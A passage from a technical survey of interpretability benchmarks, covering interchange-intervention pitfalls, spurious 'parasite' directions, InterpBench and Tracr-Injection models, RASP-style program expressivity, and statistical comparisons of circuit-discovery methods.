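In a single layer, for example, no two inputs share the same activations, so the activations identify the input. An unrestricted map can therefore compute any variable of the algorithm from the activations and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map only has to return activations that lead to the required answer, and the third assumption guarantees that some exist. Because the map itself computes the algorithm's variables, a perfect IIA gives no information about how the network computes its answers.

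Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice, even in networks that cannot do the task. They used reversible neural networks as maps and tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The algorithm's one variable records the order of the two names. On randomly initialised models of every size, the map reached an IIA of 100%. The largest model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training. With linear maps, IIA followed the model's performance much more closely.

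One reply is that such a map does not generalise. Sutter, Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting and does not guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data. When they trained a map on prompts with one set of names and tested it on prompts with others, IIA was low. An ordinary split into training and test data would not have exposed this problem, because the map scored nearly perfectly on held-out prompts that used familiar names.

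Geiger, Harding and Icard develop this reply. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a complicated map, since the map lets someone control the network. But they argue that an explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, and a map unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to do that. This seems right about explanation, but for a benchmark it makes the answer depend on which new inputs someone tests.

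Comparing trained networks with untrained ones is another useful check. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by a process with four hidden states, then tried to recover the probabilities of moving between states from the activations. In the easiest setting, the average error (a KL divergence) was 0.114 for trained networks, 0.120 for untrained networks, and 0.379 when the recovered states were shuffled. Without the untrained networks, 0.114 would have looked like good evidence that training had created the states. The advantage of trained networks was clearer when the visible symbols revealed less about the hidden state, with an error of 0.221 compared with 0.271 for untrained networks.

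### Spurious directions under linear maps

The general theorem no longer applies when the map must be linear, but some false matches remain. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with a neuron $g$ that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. No later layer uses $g$. Another direction, $m$, determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. An invertible linear map can connect the two and make the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number.

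To see how, suppose we swap the first coordinate of a linear map $A$. If $w$ is the first row of $A$ and $v$ is the first column of $A^{-1}$, the new activations are

$$h' = h_b + v\,w^{\top}(h_s - h_b), \qquad w^{\top}v = 1.$$

In the coordinates $(g, m)$, let $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (1, K)$. Swapping from "woman" into "man" changes $g$ by 2, so it changes $m$ by $2K$. If $K is large enough, the verb becomes plural, even though the network never uses gender to choose the verb. A rotation has less freedom because $v$ and $w$ must be the same unit vector. If the two inputs have the same $m$, a rotation can change $m$ by at most half their difference in $g$. This may still be enough to make the verb plural in some networks, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter assumptions.

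They found such false variables in real models using rotations followed by a linear map on only two dimensions. In Pythia-1b, subject gender appeared to control verb number. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found an apparent variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition, which rotations alone had failed to find. Three results suggest that it was spurious. The direction that separated the inputs was orthogonal to the one that changed the answer, whereas the two overlapped for ordinary subject-verb agreement. Removing both dimensions lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them, although it may have compensated for the loss. They could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a true carry variable should not allow.

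Makelov and colleagues had already warned in 2024 of a related case, where swapping activations in a subspace works by combining a direction the network ignores with a normally inactive one that affects its output. Wu and colleagues replied that using ignored directions does not in itself show that an explanation is false. Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat these earlier cases as a special kind of parasite feature, and say the fault lies in linking two causally unrelated directions.

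### Labels for distributed circuits

These objections are less serious for planting a circuit than for finding one. With DAS, researchers choose an algorithm and then search for it, which Méloux and colleagues call "what-then-where". Someone planting a circuit can choose both the algorithm and a fixed rotation before training. An untrained network would almost certainly score near chance under that rotation, so a high IIA after training would show that the weights had changed to fit the algorithm. This argument fails if the map is trained together with the weights, because a flexible map could then account for part of the high IIA.

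Even a fixed rotation does not guarantee a unique label. Suppose training puts $S$ in direction $m$, as intended, but also leaves a copy of $S$ in a direction $g$ that no later layer reads. The strictness loss does not remove the copy because swapping it has no effect. Now suppose that DAS returns the direction halfway between them, $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. If $S$ differs by $\Delta$ between the source and the base, then

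$$u\,u^{\top}\begin{bmatrix}\Delta\\ \Delta\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}\Delta\\ \Delta\end{bmatrix}.$$

This swap moves $m$ by exactly the right amount, so DAS would get a perfect IIA from a direction 45° away from the planted one. Researchers would have to decide whether to accept both directions or penalise the copy during training. They should also compare the returned direction with the planted one, in addition to measuring IIA. With a linear map, they would need to compare $v$ and $w$ separately, since one determines what the swap changes and the other what it reads from the source.

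Planted subspaces could therefore be a good test for parasite features. Researchers could include an unread variable, then check whether a method connects it to a direction that controls the answer. In a pretrained model, they have to infer such a mistake from ablations and plots, but in a network with planted subspaces they would know from the design.

### Which methods the existing models can test

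The current InterpBench labels suit methods that return heads, MLP blocks or the edges between them. Gupta and colleagues tested ACDC, subnetwork probing on components and on edges, EAP, and EAP-IG.

With these models, researchers can check whether DAS finds a variable in the right component, but not whether it finds the right direction within that component's output, because training never specified one. In many of the networks, a head works on a single number and can write along only one direction, so there would be little to find.

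Sparse autoencoders are similarly hard to test on these models. Gupta and colleagues think that a network with a known circuit should in principle be a good test, because the features ought to include the circuit's variables. They left sparse autoencoders out of the evaluation because the models are so small and have so few features that the results would mean little. Sparse autoencoders are mainly used to separate features in superposition, and single-task models hardly need superposition.

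The models with several circuits were meant to fill this gap, but Anders and Garriga-Alonso point out that the results are hard to interpret. If a sparse autoencoder does not find the expected features, either the autoencoder has failed or SIIT has not produced the intended representation. Researchers cannot tell which from labels for whole MLP blocks, because a block can write the right output with many different arrangements of features inside. Training on subspaces would help, since researchers could confirm by swapping that the planted direction carries the variable before checking whether the autoencoder finds it.

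## Writing a known algorithm into a pretrained language model

SIIT starts from random weights and produces small networks that perform only one task. Researchers can also start from a pretrained language model and train a known algorithm into it. The size, layer normalisation and most of the weights are then realistic from the start. But it is harder to ensure that the model uses the algorithm, because its hundreds of other components could do the task another way.

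### How Tracr-Injection works

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, trained RASP programs into GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers and a residual stream 1,280 dimensions wide. They used three tasks:

- Shuffle-Dyck, in which the model reads a string of round, square and curly brackets and decides whether each kind balances. Different kinds may overlap, so "[(])" is correct.
- Adding two numbers of up to three digits, as in "211 + 123 =".
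- Counting the x's in a string of up to 40 x's and y's.

The procedure is the same for each task:

1. Compile the program with Tracr. The compiled model, which has $k$ layers, serves as the teacher. For the two tasks with numbers, split every number into single digits so that both models receive the same tokens.
2. Run GPT-2 and the teacher on the same prompt. Use a learned matrix $W$ to map GPT-2's residual stream $h_i$ after layer $i$ to the teacher's smaller number of dimensions, and compare the result with the teacher's stream $c_i$:

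$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ALG}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\bigl(1 - \cos(W h_i,\ c_i)\bigr).$$

3. Add the task loss, which is the cross-entropy on the answer tokens.
4. Run GPT-2 on ordinary web text and add a KL loss for any departure from the original model's predictions. This is meant to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.
5. While training on the task, swap part of the stream after layer $k$ with another prompt in the batch. If $P$ projects onto the directions that $W$ reads, and $\tilde h_k$ is the other prompt's stream, the later layers receive

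$$h' = P h_k + (I - P)\,\tilde h_k.$$

On the counting task, for example, the subspace that $W$ reads might come from a string with three x's and everything else from a string with seven, and the model still has to answer 3. This works much like the strictness loss, but on directions instead of components. Vergara-Browne and Soto weighted the three losses equally and trained for 80,000 batches, which took about ten hours on one graphics card.

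The cosine loss is a fairly loose constraint. Many of the teacher's dimensions hold constants, positions or the tokens themselves, so the similarity can be high even if a few important variables are wrong. $W$ also had a learning rate 100 times that of GPT-2's own weights, so some of the alignment may come from $W$ learning to extract information that GPT-2 already contained. Training $W$ alone on the unmodified model would show how much of the alignment this explains.

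### Accuracy, retention and the noise test

Vergara-Browne and Soto compared their method with plain fine-tuning, which used the task loss and the KL loss but no teacher or swap. Before training, the model's perplexity on Shakespeare, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, was 569.7.

| Task | Accuracy, fine-tuning | Accuracy, Tracr-Injection | Perplexity, fine-tuning | Perplexity, Tracr-Injection |
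|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-Dyck | 100.0% | 99.9% | 569.3 | 569.9 |
| Addition | 99.7% | 95.0% | 570.1 | 572.4 |
| Counting | 99.8% | 99.2% | 571.2 | 571.4 |

The original model scored 0.0% or 0.1% on all three tasks. On a yes-or-no question like Shuffle-Dyck, a score of zero means it was not answering in the required form, so part of the improvement comes just from learning the format.

A perplexity near 570 is so high that small changes in it are weak evidence about the model's general abilities. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, is more reassuring. It was 58.8% before training and 58.8% to 58.9% after Tracr-Injection. Accuracy at judging the sentiment of reviews changed more, from 67.4% to between 64.0% and 75.2%, but each result comes from a single training run.

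To test whether the model uses the planted variables, Vergara-Browne and Soto added noise to the stream after layer $k$, either in the directions where $W$ reads the program's answer or in the same number of random directions. Noise in the answer directions did more harm at every noise level they tried. They ran this test only on Shuffle-Dyck and describe the result as partial evidence.

Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, though, because most of them probably matter little for this task. The swap in training also forced the model to get its answer from the subspace that $W$ reads, so some effect was expected. The test does not show whether the model uses the intermediate variables, such as the running count of each kind of bracket.

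### Whether the algorithm was installed

A model that runs the program should also run it on inputs unlike its training data. Vergara-Browne and Soto tried nine such input variations, and the compiled teacher could handle four of them.

| Task | Variation | Teacher can do it | Tracr-Injection | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-Dyck | Balanced string with the last bracket removed | Yes | 96.6% | 75.28% |
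| Shuffle-Dyck | Triple length | No | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Shuffle-Dyck | A new kind of bracket, "<>" | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Addition | Carrying through every digit, as in 299 + 1 | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition | Four-digit numbers | No | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Addition | Decimals | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Counting | Only x's | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting | Every y replaced by z | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
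| Counting | Triple length | No | 2.8% | 3.5% |

GPT-2 scored only 0.9% on four-digit sums and 2.8% on triple-length counting, but these tests are not a fair measure of whether it copied the teacher. Tracr fixes the maximum input length when it compiles a program, so the teacher would fail them too.

Replacing y with z is a much better test. The program ignores every character except x, so the change should make no difference, but accuracy falls from 99.2% to 4.6%. The model might, for example, subtract the number of y's from the length of the string. That gives the right count on all the training data, and $W$ could read it from the stream, but it is a different algorithm. Decoding the count from strings with z's would show whether the planted variable is wrong or the later layers misread it.

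The results for Shuffle-Dyck are better, and Tracr-Injection clearly beats plain fine-tuning on all three variations. Success at triple length is expected of the general algorithm, even though this compiled copy only handles shorter strings. But the program has no rule for "<>" at any length, and would accept a string whose only fault was an unclosed "<". The model's 99.1% score on the new brackets therefore suggests that it is doing something more general than the program.

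Vergara-Browne and Soto acknowledge that a fully injected algorithm should work on all inputs, and that the model does not seem to represent the same variables far from its training data. For two of the three tasks, it is more accurate to say that they installed the program's variables for a certain range of inputs. The model can still serve as a benchmark, because its labels have to be right only for the prompts on which researchers test a method. SIIT also checks its circuits only on inputs like those in training.

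### Why the label is weaker than SIIT's

Even on those prompts, Tracr-Injection establishes less than SIIT does, because being able to read a variable with a linear map is weak evidence that the model uses it. In a demonstration for the pyvene library, Wu and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read gender from Pythia-6.9B on sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". The classifiers reached 100% accuracy at almost every layer and position, but distributed alignment search found far fewer places where swapping the information changed the pronoun.

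The noise test does not close this gap. Suppose a model stores the count $c$ in the planted direction, but its later layers count the x's again, get $r$, and output $0.8r + 0.2c$, rounded to the nearest whole number. On ordinary prompts $r = c$, so the answer is right and $c$ is perfectly readable. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 in the planted direction makes about 62% of answers wrong, while noise in directions that no later layer reads changes no answers, so the model passes both tests. But if we replace a stored count of 3 with a stored count of 8 from another prompt, the model outputs 4 instead of 8.

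The swap after layer $k$ would not prevent this either. A compiled model keeps the tokens and positions in its stream through every layer, so they are part of the subspace the swap does not change. The later layers of GPT-2 could read the tokens from there and solve the task again. Nothing in the training prevents this, though nobody has shown that it happens.

| Property | SIIT | Tracr-Injection |
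|---|---|---|
| A linear map can read the program's variables | Not required | Trained directly |
| Replacing a variable changes the answer as the program predicts | Trained, and measured by IIA | Neither trained nor measured |
| The rest of the network does not affect the answer | Trained, and measured by SIIA | Trained at one layer, for directions outside the subspace |
| Particular heads and MLP blocks carry out each step | Specified in advance | Not specified |

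Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest using their models to benchmark circuit discovery, but Tracr-Injection has no list of correct edges (last row of the table), which makes it difficult to score a method such as ACDC that returns edges between components. InterpBench has such a list, and the RASP source also gives the role of each component. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* uses these roles to grade agents that receive a circuit and have to explain its parts.

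### Interchange intervention training on pretrained models

An obvious improvement would be to train the pretrained model with interchange interventions. Geiger and colleagues did this with BERT, but their program had a single intermediate variable. Vergara-Browne and Soto hope that distilling the compiled model's causal structure will make the algorithm generalise more reliably.

In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) made a similar change to ordinary distillation. They trained a small BERT to imitate a large one by swapping activations between two sentences in both models and penalising any difference between the models' predictions. Perplexity fell from 15.69 to 13.45 for a six-layer student. However, nobody knows what algorithm the large BERT runs, so the student cannot serve as a test case. With a compiled model as the teacher, the method would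 closely resemble the training used for InterpBench.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*, started from an actual program. Their pretrained model, T5-small, processes text in pieces of words and often has poor information about spelling. They gave each character of a token its own 16 dimensions in an early layer and allowed the values in those dimensions to be swapped between different character positions. When the task is to reverse a string, for instance, replacing the values for the last character of "abc" with those for the first character of "def" should change the answer from "cba" to "dba".

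Accuracy at reversing strings rose from 49.29% to 59.72% on familiar tokens and from 0.25% to 28.01% on unfamiliar ones. The gain on unfamiliar tokens is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues helped the model at test time by replacing each unfamiliar token with familiar ones and inserting the average representation of every character. They also reserved 256 of the 512 dimensions for other information, but no loss term stopped those dimensions from also encoding the spelling. Even on familiar tokens, the trained model failed on about 40% of strings, so it is not a reliable answer key.

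*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a pretrained model may bypass the intended route. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned language models to report the activation of one of their own neurons, which amounts to teaching them a one-step program that copies a value to the output. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports correlated well with the natural activations. But when Tang and colleagues overwrote a neuron in a late layer, at a position away from the end of the text, the reports were unrelated to the new value. The model had apparently learned to predict the activation from other information.

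They then trained on overwritten values as well. If a neuron's natural value is 0.3 and the researcher sets it to 2, the model has to report 2, so predicting 0.3 from the text no longer works. With a KL loss to limit drift, this removed most of the bypass and kept the reports of natural values accurate. The ability to report values did not transfer to neurons or layers left out of training. Tracr-Injection constrains the inside of the model more than ordinary fine-tuning does, but its training does not include setting a variable to a new value and requiring the model to give the corresponding answer.

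Nobody seems to have published a pretrained language model with a whole RASP program planted by SIIT. The strictness loss would be awkward to apply because a small program would use only a handful of GPT-2 large's 720 heads and 36 MLP blocks. The loss would have to stop the rest from affecting the task answer, while the KL loss keeps them working on ordinary text. Some of them, such as the first MLP block, may be needed just to process the prompt. Researchers would probably have to include such components in the label or leave them out of the swaps, and either choice would make the answer key less precise.

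### Writing the weights by hand

Other researchers avoid training the language model. According to *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), Neural Comprehension compiles RASP rules into separate modules that take over the output when a rule applies. *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* proposes an internal module with a library of ready-made programs. These designs can help a model compute, but they are little use for testing circuit discovery, because the algorithm stays in a module that looks nothing like the rest of the system.

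Writing weights by hand into the existing layers has worked less well. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to patch Qwen3.5-0.8B to convert compass directions into "left", "right", "ahead" or "behind" for an observer facing a given way. They wrote part of this mapping into eight neurons. The model's accuracy at stating the mapping rose from 26.7% to 65.3%, but it answered only 10 of 32 test questions correctly, up from 7.

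Training a very small adapter on worked solutions raised accuracy to 100% on the full set of 128 questions. When Yang and colleagues left certain combinations of heading and answer out of the training, two larger adapters scored only 50% and 33% on them. An adapter would correctly write that right is south, then conclude "behind", the usual answer for south when facing north. The adapters trained on all combinations also reduced accuracy at comparing distances from over 90% to 2% or less, because the model treated these questions as direction problems. Tests like LAMBADA could easily miss this damage, so Tracr-Injection models need testing on tasks similar to the one they were given an algorithm for.

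Sah widens the residual stream because it lacks free space. The arithmetic circuits add 1,140 dimensions to Granite 4.2 3B and 2,555 to Qwen 3.5 4B, which both start with 2,560. On sums and products of numbers with up to six digits, the circuits computed the right answer 99.17% and 100% of the time, and perplexity stayed the same to two decimal places. Clearing space inside Granite's existing stream instead raised its perplexity from 14.3 to over 1,700.

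Sah's compiler sets every weight in the circuit, so researchers know its edges exactly. But the original model can also do some arithmetic. With the added dimensions in place but the circuit switched off, Qwen answered 73.3% of one set of problems correctly. On those problems, a discovery method could find both the compiled circuit and a natural one for arithmetic, and the natural one would count as a mistake because the answer key contains only the compiled circuit.

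## Which algorithms the benchmarks contain and which they leave out

SIIT and Tracr-Injection both start from a written program, so a benchmark made with them can contain only algorithms that someone has managed to write, compile and train into a network. Each of these steps excludes some kinds of algorithm. The tasks left in InterpBench are mostly very simple, and many have the same circuit.

### Getting a task into the benchmark

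InterpBench takes 59 of its programs from TracrBench, and GPT-4 wrote another 26 from a few examples. Thurnherr and Scheurer chose TracrBench's 121 tasks mainly by asking language models for simple algorithms and picking suitable ones by hand. They had GPT-4 write a program for each task, of which 49 were correct, and wrote the rest themselves. Most of the programs call about six RASP functions, and the longest makes 43 calls.

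They also tested several language models on 101 of the tasks, with 20 other programs as examples in the prompt. To pass, a program had to run without errors, give the right answers on 1,000 inputs, get through Tracr's validator and compile into a transformer that also gave the right answers. With five attempts at each task, GPT-4-turbo succeeded on 57. When it could write the programs in Python instead, it passed 96% of the tasks.

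GPT-4-turbo succeeded mostly on easy programs. When Thurnherr and Scheurer weighted each task by its number of RASP calls, it scored 0.29 out of 1. They suspect it had seen little RASP in training. RASP is also unlike most languages, because a program can't loop over or branch on its input. The prompt may have lowered the score slightly, since one of its worked examples takes the length of each token instead of the length of the sequence, and so would fail on numbers.

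These results date from 2024. Language models have become much better at programming since then, but nobody seems to have repeated the test on current ones. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (2026) is the nearest new result. It presents the first automatic method for building programs in C-RASP, a restricted relative of RASP, from examples of strings to accept and reject, but it does not test language models. If current language models can write RASP reliably, the main limits are the compiler and the training.

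Tracr's limits on vocabulary, input length (10 elements for TracrBench) and the size of lookup tables rule out some programs. Thurnherr and Scheurer narrowed the choice further by instructing the language models not to use `aggregate` to average several positions, which excludes programs like `frac_prevs`. Only three InterpBench tasks have numerical outputs, all of them fractions of the tokens so far, and none comes from TracrBench.

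Even a program that compiles may fail in SIIT training. TracrBench's published list has 101 tasks, and by my count 43 of them apply one function to each token separately. InterpBench contains about 40 of these but only 18 of the other 58, so it strongly favours tasks that do not involve moving information between positions. Sorting, ranking, finding the median and checking for palindromes are all missing. Some of the missing programs probably failed to train, as did most of the additional TracrBench programs that Tan and colleagues tried.

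### What the tasks compute

Gupta and colleagues give a one-line description of each task. Going by these descriptions, there are 84 different tasks apart from indirect object identification (IOI):

| What each output depends on | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only the token at the same position | 51 | Take the cosine, test for a prime, abbreviate a word |
| The token and its position | 5 | Set every third element to zero |
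| Tokens at other positions | 28 | Reverse the input, count the a's, divide by the largest element |

Nine of the 51 tasks in the first row are trigonometric or hyperbolic functions. The tasks in the first two rows make up two thirds of the total, and a network could do any of them without attention heads.

The 16 main models are only slightly more varied. In eight of them, the published effect of mean ablation is the same for the most and least important components in the circuit, which suggests that the circuit has only one component. If so, a discovery method only has to find a single MLP block and the edges into and out of it.

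Sources differ on how many IOI models InterpBench contains. Gupta and colleagues describe 85 models based on Tracr programs and one IOI model. Tan and colleagues count 84 Tracr-based models and two IOI models, the second a version of IOI for next-token prediction. A repeated entry may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues' two lists have 85 entries in total, but removing consecutive duplicates appears on both, which leaves 84 distinct tasks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes all 86 models as RASP programs, which fits neither count.

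### Different tasks with the same circuit

Thurnherr and Scheurer show how to test for primes in RASP. Nearly all the work happens in an ordinary Python function, `primecheck`, and the RASP part is one line:

```
rasp.Map(lambda x: primecheck(x), rasp.tokens)
```

Tracr compiles this line to a lookup table in an MLP block, so the transformer never tests a number for divisors. Replacing `primecheck` with a cosine would change the table's entries, but the circuit would still run from the token embedding through one MLP block to the output. The published `primecheck` wrongly classes 4 as a prime because its loop stops before trying 2. Correcting this mistake would change one entry in the table but not the circuit.

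Tan and colleagues wanted to avoid having related models in both their training and test data. They treated two models as related if, for example, their programs had the same structure, their programs provably behaved the same way, or their circuits were equal. Of the 84 models based on programs, they excluded 48 because their circuits were the same as those of eight models they kept, one because it was defective, and two because they were related to test cases.

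That left 33 models from InterpBench, and they added eight of their own. The 41 models formed only 23 unrelated groups. One group of eight models has circuits of one to three edges, while the largest circuit in the test set has 66.

Altogether, 56 of the original models have only eight different circuits among them, so the 83 working models have at most 35.

Running a method on several networks that have the same circuit but different weights shows how much the method's score depends on the training run. It adds little evidence about whether the method works on other circuits.

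### How repeats distort a significance test

Significance tests usually treat every task as independent evidence. To see how repeated circuits can affect these tests, suppose that each of the eight shared circuits has seven models and that the other 27 models all have different circuits. Suppose also that methods A and B each perform the same way on all models with the same circuit, and that A beats B on six of the eight shared circuits and on 14 of the other 27.

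If we count models, A wins on $6 \times 7 + 14 = 56$ out of 83. If both methods were equally likely to win each time, the chance of a result at least this lopsided would be about 0.002 (the two-sided p-value from a sign test), which looks like strong evidence for A. If we count each circuit once, A wins on only 20 out of 35, and the p-value is 0.50.

Averages have the same problem. If $m_i$ models share circuit $i$ and all get the same score, the average over all models is only as precise as an average over

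$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i m_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i m_i^2} = \frac{83^2}{8 \times 7^2 + 27} \approx 16$$

independent circuits. This effective sample size is even smaller than 35, because the eight repeated circuits dominate the average. It would be smaller still if some of them had many more models than others.

Perfect agreement between models with the same circuit is the worst case. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 27. Researchers could estimate the correlation from the repeats, or avoid the problem by averaging the scores for each circuit before running a test.

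Gupta and colleagues ran their significance tests on only the 16 main models, which avoids most of the repeats. But eight of those models seem to have one-component circuits. If those eight counted as one result, there would be nine independent results instead of 16, and the smallest p-value a two-sided sign test could give would rise from 0.00003 to 0.004.

### What RASP-like languages can express

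More varied programs would help, but a program that compiles may still compute something that transformers rarely learn. One example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of a's. A Tracr program can count the a's and look up the answer in a table. For strings of up to 10 tokens, the table needs 11 entries, one for each possible count, but no finite table covers strings of every length.

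Theorists therefore study restricted versions of RASP in which one program must work at all lengths. The best known is C-RASP (Counting RASP), which *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) describes as the standard formalism for studying what decoder-only transformers can do. A C-RASP program gives a yes-or-no answer at each position. It can count how many positions so far meet a condition, compare sums of these counts with fixed numbers, and combine the results with "and" and "not".

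For example, let $\#[\varphi]$ be the number of positions so far where $\varphi$ is true, and let $o$ and $c$ stand for opening and closing brackets. A string of brackets is balanced if, at its last position,

$$\#[o] - \#[c] = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \#\bigl[\,\#[c] - \#[o] > 0\,\bigr] = 0.$$

The first condition requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second counts the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far, and requires that count to be zero. This program has depth 2 because one count is inside another. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) restates a theorem that C-RASP programs of depth $k$ recognise exactly the same sets of strings as transformers of depth $k$ with fixed numerical precision.

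C-RASP cannot express parity in general, but it can if the number of a's is at most $k$. The program checks whether the count is 0, or 2, or 4, and so on up to $k$, so it gets longer as $k$ grows. Checking whether there are more than $k$ a's takes only one comparison, and its program grows only with the number of digits in $k$.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, use this difference to explain a failure of length generalisation. Researchers had conjectured that transformers trained on short strings generalise to longer ones if and only if C-RASP can express the task. But transformers fail to generalise on parity even when strings are limited to as few as 50 a's, a task C-RASP can express. For two fragments of C-RASP, Zetzsche and colleagues prove that a number of training strings exponential in the program's length is enough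 to identify the right program. That number is exponential in $k$ for parity on strings with at most $k$ a's, but only polynomial in $k$ for checking whether a string has more than $k$ a's. In their experiments, transformers generalised much better on the second task.

This explanation is plausible, but the theorem gives an upper bound for an idealised learner that can compare every possible program with the data. It does not prove that gradient descent needs exponentially many strings to learn parity.

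Other languages can express more than RASP. Vergara-Browne and Soto point out that PSL, which Smolensky and colleagues compile into a modified transformer, is Turing complete. But nobody seems to have used PSL to build a collection of trained networks with known circuits.

### What transformers tend to learn

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed an earlier version of the conjecture, using a learnable subset of RASP called RASP-L. They expect a transformer to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data rule out any shorter program that fails on long inputs. For example, networks they trained to count from one number to another were almost perfect on sequences of up to 150 tokens when the maximum training length was at least 60.

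According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), transformers generalise to longer inputs when counting, finding the most common token, sorting, and copying strings without repeated tokens, all of which have RASP-L programs. They generalise poorly on addition, parity and copying strings with repeated tokens, which have no known RASP-L programs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports a similar divide for C-RASP. Networks trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate on strings of up to 500 symbols if C-RASP could express the task. On other tasks, their accuracy fell as the strings got longer.

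These sets differ from what a transformer can represent because a transformer won't necessarily learn a solution it can represent. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains that a transformer can represent tasks outside C-RASP at a given length, but longer inputs require a bigger network or larger weights. If training favours simpler solutions, it will tend to find one that works only at the lengths in the training data.

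A task that a short program can solve is not necessarily easy to learn. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that RASP describes what transformers can express more than what they can learn. A large network starts from random weights that mix many computations, and training may not find the short program among them.

Success on long inputs is also only indirect evidence of which algorithm a network has learned. Zhou and colleagues explicitly do not claim that trained weights resemble a compiled program. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) examined the networks directly. They rewrote small trained transformers as programs in a dialect of RASP, then removed every part that had little effect on the answers. For one network that finds the most common character in a string, this reduced a program of more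 than 16 million lines to three.

They counted a decompilation as successful if the program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs? | Decompiled successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| Algorithmic tasks | No | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 9 of 14 |
| Formal languages | No | 0 of 3 |

This is the best evidence so far that ordinary training can produce short RASP-like algorithms, which makes RASP a reasonable source of circuits to plant. But Huang and colleagues kept the network that generalised best for each task, so a network from a typical training run may be harder to decompile. Their method can also fail on a network that does run a short program, for instance if they can't replace its layer normalisation with a linear operation.

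The learned algorithm may also differ from the one a programmer would choose. Huang and colleagues' sorting network writes its answer one token at a time, looking for the smallest number larger than the one it has just written, whereas `sort_unique` counts smaller tokens. Some of this difference comes from the format of the task, but Huang and colleagues also recovered two different programs from networks trained on the same copying task.

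SIIT trains a network to run a chosen program, whether or not ordinary training would produce that program. A SIIT network and an ordinarily trained one could therefore solve the same task with different algorithms, and a difference between them might come from the algorithms rather than from how realistic the weights are. To avoid this, researchers could first decompile the ordinary network and then use SIIT to train another network to run the algorithm they find.

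### What is missing

Even a much larger set of RASP programs would leave out some of what pretrained language models do, such as factual recall. A language model has to combine the several tokens of a name, identify which fact the prompt requires, and store a vast number of facts in shared weights. None of the 84 programs involves anything similar. Adding a program that maps each country to its capital would not fill this gap, because it would compile to the same circuit as the cosine, and InterpBench arguably has too many lookup tables already.

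The programs also have one right answer for each input, whereas a language model predicting the next word has to spread its probability over many reasonable continuations. Even the numerical tasks, where the answer can be a fraction, have a single right answer. To build a benchmark network that spreads its probability in this way, researchers would need a program that outputs probabilities and a test of whether a swap changes them by the right amounts.

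A simpler algorithm that InterpBench leaves out is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. No InterpBench task matches this description, though RASP can express it easily. Huang and colleagues' network uses this algorithm to copy strings without repeated tokens. Attention heads that do the same, called induction heads, also occur in pretrained language models.

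Competing heuristics are harder to add. A network might judge whether brackets balance from the last token, the length of the string and a rough count of each kind of bracket, with each clue shifting the answer a little. Researchers could write a program that adds up such clues, but every InterpBench program uses a single method.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the networks they could not decompile may rely on heuristics that no short program can describe. They also doubt that a simple RASP program could describe a whole language model, though a model might contain such programs for particular tasks. If so, InterpBench covers the behaviours that are easiest to describe, and discovery methods may perform better on it than they would on other behaviours.

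## How interpretability methods score on these models and on pretrained language models

In 2024 Gupta and colleagues ran five discovery methods on the 16 main InterpBench models and calculated each method's edge AUROC on every task. The methods were ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, and two versions of subnetwork probing, one that learns a mask over components and one that learns a mask over edges.

The table gives all ten comparisons. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen score from the first method is higher than a randomly chosen score from the second, with ties counting as half. By the convention the paper uses, an effect above 0.71 is large and one below 0.56 is negligible.

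| Comparison | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC over EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG over EAP | 0.0006 | 0.889 |
| Edge probing over EAP | 0.00003 | 0.887 |
| Component probing over EAP | 0.0002 | 0.844 |
| ACDC over component probing | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| EAP-IG over component probing | 0.001 | 0.684 |
| Edge probing over component probing | 0.016 | 0.645 |
| ACDC over EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |
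| ACDC over edge probing | 0.028 | 0.541 |
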